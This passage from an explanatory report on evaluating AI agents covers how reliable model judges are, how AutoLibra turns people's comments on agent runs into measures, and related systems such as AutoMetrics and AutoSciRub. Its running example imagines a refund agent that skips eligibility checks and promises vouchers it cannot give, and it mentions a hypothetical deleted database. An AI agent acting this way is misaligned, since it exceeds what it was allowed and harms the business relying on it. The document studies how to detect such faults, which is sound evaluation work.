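The sample size limits how precisely the shop can estimate the share of skipped checks. If the 10% came from 10 wrong flags in 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for f is about 5% to 18%. The true share of skipped checks could be anywhere from 3% to 18%, even if r is exactly 90%. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of its flags could be wrong if 5% of real runs were faulty.

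Expert labels can also correct a ranking. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that AgentRewardBench's experts put Claude first, while GPT-4o mini as the judge put GPT-4o first. Adjusting the weaker evaluators' verdicts with some of the expert labels made those verdicts better at predicting the remaining labels, for every combination of evaluator and agent.

Several things remain unchecked, including rare behaviour. If people read 300 runs that the judge passed and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed runs have any. In 10,000 passed runs, that still allows for almost 100 missed cases, which is too many if each one involves a deleted database.

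The human labels contain mistakes. When a second expert relabelled some of AgentRewardBench's runs, the two experts agreed on whether a run succeeded 89.3% of the time. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and rejected 8. The paper also found that its judges agreed with people less about the process than about the outcome, which it attributes to the process being more subjective. Amazon's team agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 airline tasks (a kappa of 0.64).

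A validated judge can also become less accurate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses 35 coding agents to test whether a fixed judge's errors change as developers replace the agents it grades. Even changing the software that runs the judge can affect how many faults it flags. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version of that software, with the same model and nearly the same prompt, the judge flagged 20% to 26% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, compared with 34% to 76% before.

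Finally, a labelled sample measures only how well a judge applies its rubric. If the shop validates a judge for skipped eligibility checks, the results won't show that an agent has started promising vouchers. Somebody has to read runs without a rubric and write down what they notice, and those notes can become criteria for the next rubric.

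## Building measures from people's comments on runs

In AutoLibra, people read an agent's runs and write down what they liked and disliked. Language models then turn the comments into a short list of measures that a model judge can apply to new runs. Zhu and colleagues modelled this on thematic analysis, in which social scientists label passages of text and then group the labels into themes.

### From comments to measures

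Each run received one comment. Annotators commented on 100 runs from each of three datasets: the web benchmarks WebArena and WebVoyager, and Sotopia, in which agents act out social situations. A fourth dataset, CoGym, has agents working with a person on jobs such as planning a trip, and it already included users' comments on 197 runs. The annotators read each run as text, step by step. They were asked to name specific good or bad behaviour and avoid general remarks such as "The agent is good at solving the task". Each comment took less than five minutes.

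GPT-4o then splits each comment into separate points and finds the part of the run that each point refers to. The result is a set of triples, which Zhu and colleagues call aspects:

(behaviour, feedback, sign)

One CoGym user praised the agent's consistent travel plan but complained that the agent froze in the last few minutes. This comment gives two aspects, a positive one about the agent drawing up a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives and a negative one about the freeze. Runs usually produced one to five aspects, with an average of one to two.

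Next, OpenAI's o3-mini sorts the aspects from all the runs into N groups. Another CoGym user liked how quickly the agent wrote and ran a Python script. This praise belongs with the complaint about freezing, even though the tasks differ, because both concern how promptly the agent responds. Each group becomes a measure, with a definition, a list of good behaviours and a list of bad ones. Zhu and colleagues prompt the model to group only very similar behaviours, but not to tie a measure to one website or character. They had first tried k-means, a standard statistical method, but it mostly grouped the aspects by task.

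To evaluate a run, o3-mini gives it +1, −1 or "not applicable" on each measure. The agent's score on a measure is the number of +1s divided by the total number of +1s and −1s.

Suppose the shop's staff comment on the refund runs, including run E, in which the agent worked out from the purchase date that the customer was eligible. Their comments might lead to two measures, which a perfect judge would score like this:

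| Run | What the agent does | Establishes eligibility before paying | Carries the request through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All six steps | +1 | +1 |
| B | Every step except the eligibility check | −1 | +1 |
| C | The first four steps, all correctly, then stops | +1 | −1 |
| D | Nothing | Not applicable | −1 |
| E | Works out eligibility without the tool | +1 | +1 |
| Score | | 3/4 | 3/5 |

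Only A and E get the same verdicts, and both are good runs. The gate for rule-breaking didn't distinguish B from C, and unordered subgoals didn't distinguish B from E. But run D isn't counted in the eligibility score, so an agent that rarely gets as far as a refund could score 100% from one or two runs. The shop should report how many runs each score is based on.

### Coverage and redundancy

AutoLibra also tests its measures against the comments. GPT-4o takes each aspect of a comment and looks for the judge's verdict that best matches it. Praise can match only a positive verdict, and criticism only a negative one. Two numbers summarise the result over all the runs:

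coverage = aspects with a matching verdict / all aspects

redundancy = verdicts that match no aspect / all verdicts

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a WebVoyager run. The agent had to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa, but it chose a slow-cooked chicken stew. The annotator's comment had two aspects, that the recipe lacked the required ingredients and that the agent had found it efficiently. The judge gave two positive verdicts, on the search query and the buttons the agent used, and two negative ones, on the choice of recipe and the missing quinoa. It marked the other measures as not applicable.

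The verdict about the quinoa matches the complaint about ingredients. No verdict matches the praise for efficiency, because the judge marked the efficiency measure as not applicable. Coverage is therefore 1/2, and redundancy is 3/4.

Coverage depends on the judge as well as on the measures. The efficiency measure was suitable, but it didn't help because the judge didn't apply it.

Redundancy is harder to interpret because it counts all unmatched verdicts alike, whether they are false, trivial, or true observations that the annotator left out. The search query, for example, may well have been good, even though the annotator didn't mention it. Redundancy is also bound to be high when comments are short. If a comment has *a* aspects, the judge gives *v* verdicts, and each aspect matches at most one verdict, then redundancy is at least 1 − *a*/*v*. For the recipe run, that minimum is 50%, even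 with perfect measures and a perfect judge.

A vague measure can still have high coverage and low redundancy. A single measure called "behaves well" would produce one verdict per run, and that verdict could match almost any comment with the same sign, positive or negative. But a developer would learn little more from this measure than from the success score. AutoLibra relies on the clustering prompt to keep the measures specific.

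### How many measures to keep

Using more measures covers more of the comments, up to a point, but also produces more verdicts about things nobody commented on. Zhu and colleagues prioritize coverage. They generate 20 sets of 4 to 13 measures, keep those whose coverage is within one percentage point of the highest, and choose the least redundant of these. They then repeat the search, using set sizes within two measures of the chosen set's size, until the figures stabilize, usually within three rounds.

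Suppose the best set covers 88% of the aspects with 66% redundancy, a second covers 87.5% with 58% redundancy, and a third covers 85% with 50% redundancy. The rule selects the second set. Zhu and colleagues also tried more elaborate searches, including genetic algorithms, but none did better. Coverage levelled off at 6 to 10 measures, depending on the dataset.

The one-point tolerance can exclude measures of rare behaviour. With 80 runs and an average of 1.5 aspects per run, there are about 120 aspects, each worth about 0.8 points of coverage. If only one annotator notices an agent promising a voucher it can't give, a measure for such promises adds less than a point of coverage. It probably also adds redundancy, since the judge will approve of many runs for not making such promises, which nobody comments on. A set without the measure would then rank higher under the rule, although the shop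 would want to keep the measure.

### How well the measures match the comments

The best coverage was 88% on WebArena and WebVoyager but only 60% on Sotopia, probably because Sotopia's tasks are so varied. Removing the lists of good and bad behaviours reduced coverage on CoGym by up to 30%.

Zhu and colleagues held out a random 20% of the runs to check that the measures didn't only fit the comments used to build them. Coverage on these runs was less than 5% lower. That is encouraging, but a dataset of 100 runs has only 20 held-out runs, with about 30 aspects in total. If the measures cover 85% of those aspects, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. For three of the four datasets, the same group of people wrote both sets of comments, so the test doesn't show that the measures would cover what other people notice.

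Human experts also reviewed a sample of the models' work, 40 cases for each step on each of five datasets. They marked a case correct only if they found no fault in it.

| Step | Average share correct | Lowest share on any dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting comments and locating the behaviour | 0.95 | 0.93 (WebVoyager and Baba-Is-AI) |
| Judging the runs | 0.92 | 0.85 (Sotopia) |
| Matching verdicts to comments | 0.90 | 0.83 (WebVoyager) |

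These rates are high, but a match between a comment and a verdict depends on all three steps being correct. If the errors are independent, that happens about 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 = 79% of the time. The reviewers also saw the model's answers when they marked them, which is an easier test for the model than comparing its answers with labels that people wrote independently. TRAIL made that comparison, and model judges did very badly on it.

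Nobody checked the clustering directly, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 aspects by hand. Zhu and colleagues regard coverage and redundancy as an indirect check, but it is a weak one because different groupings can have the same coverage. If the model put skipped eligibility checks and slow replies into a single measure, comments about either could still match a verdict. The shop would get one score for both problems and couldn't tell which to fix.

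### The measures beside experts' categories

Researchers had already drawn up categories for three of the datasets. The WebVoyager paper, for example, had sorted the agent's failures into four kinds, and Zhu and colleagues matched these with AutoLibra's measures.

| Experts' category | Share of failures | AutoLibra's measures, with the frequency of −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation stuck | 44% | Error recovery (15%), step efficiency (13%), navigation accuracy (11%), handling of access barriers (2%) |
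| Visual grounding issue | 25% | None |
| Hallucination | 22% | Accuracy of information and verification (16%) |
| Prompt misalignment | 9% | Relevance of the result (9%) |
| None | – | Quality of the final summary (18%), search strategy (7%) |

The four measures for "navigation stuck" are more useful to a developer than the single category, because an agent that can't get past a login page needs a different fix from one that keeps clicking the same unresponsive button. AutoLibra also identified weak summaries and poor search strategies, which are not on the experts' list.

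However, the percentages are not directly comparable. The experts assigned each failure to one category, so their figures add up to 100%. AutoLibra can give a run several negative verdicts, even if the run succeeds. So the 41% total for the four navigation measures doesn't confirm the experts' 44%.

AutoLibra found nothing that corresponds to visual grounding issues, where the agent misreads what is on the screen. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to AutoLibra using only what an agent does, not the model's internal representations. The choice of agents may be a simpler explanation, since the earlier version of the paper limits its scope to agents that work from text, and these can't misread screenshots they never see. But the annotators also read the web pages as text, and people who see only text would miss these issues even in agents that do use screenshots.

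Sotopia's designers proposed seven dimensions of social intelligence. AutoLibra recovered goal completion and split believability into three measures (natural conversation, consistent personality, and use of the character's background). It also added measures for negotiation tactics, for adapting to the conversation, and for responding promptly and knowing when to stop. It produced no counterparts for the other five dimensions. Zhu and colleagues say that goal completion and believability often capture three of these (knowledge, secrets and financial benefit). The remaining two, relationships and social rules, concern uncommon behaviour that AutoLibra missed. Such omissions are to be expected given the one-point tolerance, and they are a drawback for anyone worried about rare but serious misconduct.

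On CoGym, the nine measures built from users' comments together correspond to all five of the experts' failure categories. The frequencies agree only loosely. For example, the experts found poor situational awareness 40% of the time, while the corresponding measure, following instructions, was negative 24% of the time.

### Tuning an agent on the measures

If the measures describe what is holding an agent back, improving its scores on them should also raise its success rate. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Baba-Is-AI, the puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. In one puzzle, the agent starts by controlling a character called Baba. It has to change the rule "baba is you" to "door is you" so that it controls a door on the far side of a wall, then form the rule "ball is win" and move the door to the ball.

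In the version published at ICLR, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the game, ran AutoLibra's steps and rewrote the agent's prompt. The experiment had three stages. Before each one, people commented on 18 runs, three for each of six tasks out of the game's 40. Their comments produced five measures before the first stage, five more before the second and one more before the third. During a stage, the agent played the six tasks repeatedly, and the model revised the prompt to improve the agent's scores on the measures. Zhu and colleagues also tracked the success rate on all 40 tasks, but did not use it as a target.

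Zhu and colleagues report that success rose by 20%. They don't say in the text whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, and they don't give the agent's starting rate as a number. Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 50.8% on a public leaderboard for the game. If the agent started there, a gain of 20 percentage points would take it to about 71%, and a relative gain of 20% to about 61%. Success also fell in the last stage, when the agent began to overthink, but they show this drop only in a graph, so its size is unclear.

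An older experiment, kept in an appendix of the ICLR version, has clearer numbers. The agent used GPT-4o, and two authors, rather than a model, revised the prompt.

| Success rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 tasks | 30% | 40% | 43% | 55% |
| The 34 tasks not used for comments | 33% | 40% | 44% | 53% |

On the 34 unseen tasks, the gain was therefore 20 percentage points. (The earlier version gives two starting rates, 33.3% in a table and 25% in the text. The 33.3% rate fits the unseen tasks.) If every task counts equally, success on the six tasks people had commented on would have risen from roughly 10% to roughly 65%. Some of the improvement was specific to those six tasks, but much of it carried over to the rest.

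It is less clear how much of the gain was due to AutoLibra. By the last round, the prompt contained a worked example, a procedure for each type of puzzle and advice on how to push blocks. It also gave positions as coordinates instead of the earlier distances from the agent. Two people who had read the runs closely might have written much of this without any measures. Comparing the result with a prompt written directly from the comments would show what the measures add, but Zhu and colleagues don't report such a comparison for either experiment. Task success may also have guided the revisions after all. In the appendix's pseudocode, Zhu and colleagues keep revising the prompt until the score from playing the tasks goes up, and that looks like the game's own score.

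The measures were useful for diagnosis. After the last round, the GPT-4o agent scored 87.5% for recognising the win condition, up from 35%, but only 5.3% for constructing a rule that lets it win, up from zero. A developer who knew only that the agent solved 55% of the tasks could not have known to work on rule construction. One measure, for how the agent deals with objects that can't move, first appeared in the last round. AutoLibra added it by keeping the existing definitions and looking in the new comments for behaviour that those definitions didn't cover. This answers the complaint about emergent behaviour fairly directly, as long as somebody comments on the behaviour.

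In the earlier version, Zhu and colleagues also trained a web agent built on a small Llama model. They scored sample runs on AutoLibra's measures and trained the agent on the 10% with the highest totals. Over three rounds, its average score on the measures rose from 45.9% to 69.9%, but its success rate on WebVoyager rose only from 34.8% to 39.7%. Choosing the runs by whether a judge thought they had reached the goal brought no significant improvement. The comparison is useful, but the success rate gain from using AutoLibra's measures is small, and if each of WebVoyager's 643 tasks was run once, it would fall just short of statistical significance in a simple test. The ICLR version leaves out this experiment.

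### Whether this removes the need for experts

Zhu and colleagues argue that commenting on a run is much easier than designing a measure. At five minutes each, 100 comments take only about eight hours, and the resulting measures apply to every task in the dataset. By comparison, TheAgentCompany's team spent about 17 hours on each task.

But five of the authors, who describe themselves in the earlier version as experts in AI agents, wrote the comments for every dataset except CoGym. They also say in that version that they did not examine how the annotators' experience affected the measures. The evidence that ordinary users can replace experts therefore comes from CoGym alone. It is good evidence for that kind of work, since a traveller can easily tell whether an itinerary is consistent or whether the agent has frozen.

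Other faults take more knowledge to notice. A reader who doesn't know when the holder of a financial option should cash it in early won't complain if an agent's pricing program gets this wrong. AutoLibra still needs an expert who can recognise such a fault in a finished run, but that is easier than predicting every fault in advance.

The choice of commenter can reverse a measure. The customer in run B got her refund quickly and might praise the agent for not making a fuss. If other customers agree, AutoLibra could produce a measure that rewards fast refunds, with run B as an example of good behaviour. Its coverage could still be 100%, because coverage doesn't measure what the comments leave out.

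If another measure did pick up the skipped check, its verdict on run B would match none of the customers' comments and would count as redundant. So the shop shouldn't only try to minimise redundancy. Somebody should also read a sample of the unmatched negative verdicts, because each one is either a mistake by the judge or a problem the commenters missed.

### Learning from ratings

Companies often have ratings but no written comments. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds measures from fewer than 100 signals, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of five, or whether a programmer accepted a suggested edit. Diyi Yang co-wrote both this paper and AutoLibra. Because ratings come without reasons, the system has to propose criteria that people may care about and test them against the ratings.

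A language model first writes 17 candidate measures from a description of the task and the human feedback. The system adds a bank of 48 existing measures from language research and keeps the most relevant candidates. It then combines them by partial least squares regression. Let X be a table of standardised scores, with a row for each output and a column for each measure, and let y be the human ratings. The regression finds the weights w, with a total length of 1, that maximise

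cov(Xw, y)²

The combined score is t = Xw, and the predicted rating is βt, where β = tᵀy / tᵀt. With standardised scores, each measure's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. Ryan and colleagues keep the measures with the largest weights and refit the regression. Finally, they remove any model-written measure that correlates negatively with the ratings.

They chose this kind of regression because it still works when there are as many measures as ratings and the measures overlap. The user gets a report showing each measure's weight. AutoLibra doesn't weight its measures, and when Zhu and colleagues needed a single number to select runs for training, they added up the scores.

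Ryan and colleagues compared the results with human ratings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that a measure orders the same way people do minus the share it orders the opposite way. The table compares AutoMetrics with an ordinary model judge given the instructions originally written for human raters.

| Task | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o mini | Judge, GPT-4o mini |
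| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplifying sentences | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Helpfulness of a chatbot | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Product descriptions | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Code edits | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Travel planning (CoGym) | 0.37 | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.20 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Even its best result, 0.38, means it ordered about 69% of pairs correctly, assuming no ties, when guessing would get 50%. The one comparison where it did not do better was on CoGym, the only one of these tasks in which an agent works with a user over many steps. AutoMetrics did well there with one model but no better than chance with the other. CoGym had only 72 rated examples and the margins of error are wide, so these results are weak evidence about agents either way.

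What people fail to notice also affects their ratings. Suppose that in the refund task, the customers in runs A, B and E give a thumbs-up because they got their money, and the customer in run C gives a thumbs-down. The correlation between these ratings and the verdicts on establishing eligibility is −0.33. Since a model wrote the measure, AutoMetrics would remove it. If the shop's staff rated the same four runs and marked B down as well as C, the correlation would be +0.58. Four runs are far too few for a real regression, but the same thing would happen with 80 if customers consistently liked getting refunds without a check.

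### Writing the criteria before the run or after it

AutoLibra and AutoMetrics both need finished work to learn from. In August 2026, *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* introduced AutoSciRub, which writes a rubric for a scientific research agent before the agent starts. Research instructions often don't specify which analyses to run or what would count as enough evidence, so AutoSciRub breaks the instruction into small scientific goals, consults the relevant literature and the task's data, and writes criteria that can be checked one by one. The rubric guides the agent while it works. Afterwards, the system looks for criteria the agent hasn't met, and the agent revises its report and supporting files.

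The procedure raised ResearchClawBench scores by an average of 2.08 points across three language models using the same agent software, and by 2.95 points across three kinds of agent software using the same model. On 20 randomly chosen tasks from AstaBench's end-to-end discovery set, the average gain was 16.8 points. These gains show that the procedure as a whole helps, but not how good the rubrics are as measures, because the agent also benefited from extra guidance and a chance to revise.

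A rubric written in advance can keep an agent from leaving out an analysis that any specialist would expect. It needs no comments, so it is available for the first run. But like PaperBench's rubrics, it can include only what a person or model came up with beforehand.

People can't fully state their criteria in advance either. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people revise their criteria while grading, because seeing outputs changes their idea of what to look for. Their tool, EvalGen, allows for this. According to Ryan and colleagues, it collects a small amount of feedback on outputs, proposes criteria from it, and lets a person and a language model refine them over several rounds.

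This favours AutoLibra's approach over a fixed rubric, but it also means that comments on earlier and later runs may apply different standards. Suppose a member of the shop's staff comments on 100 runs and realises only after the first 50 that skipped eligibility checks matter. If the agent skips the check in five runs from each half, the comments mention only the later five. A judge that correctly flags all ten runs will have half of these verdicts counted as redundant. AutoLibra's later rounds don't correct this, because they add new measures and examples but leave the earlier definitions unchanged. The shop could correct it by having the same person review the first 50 runs again using the new measure.
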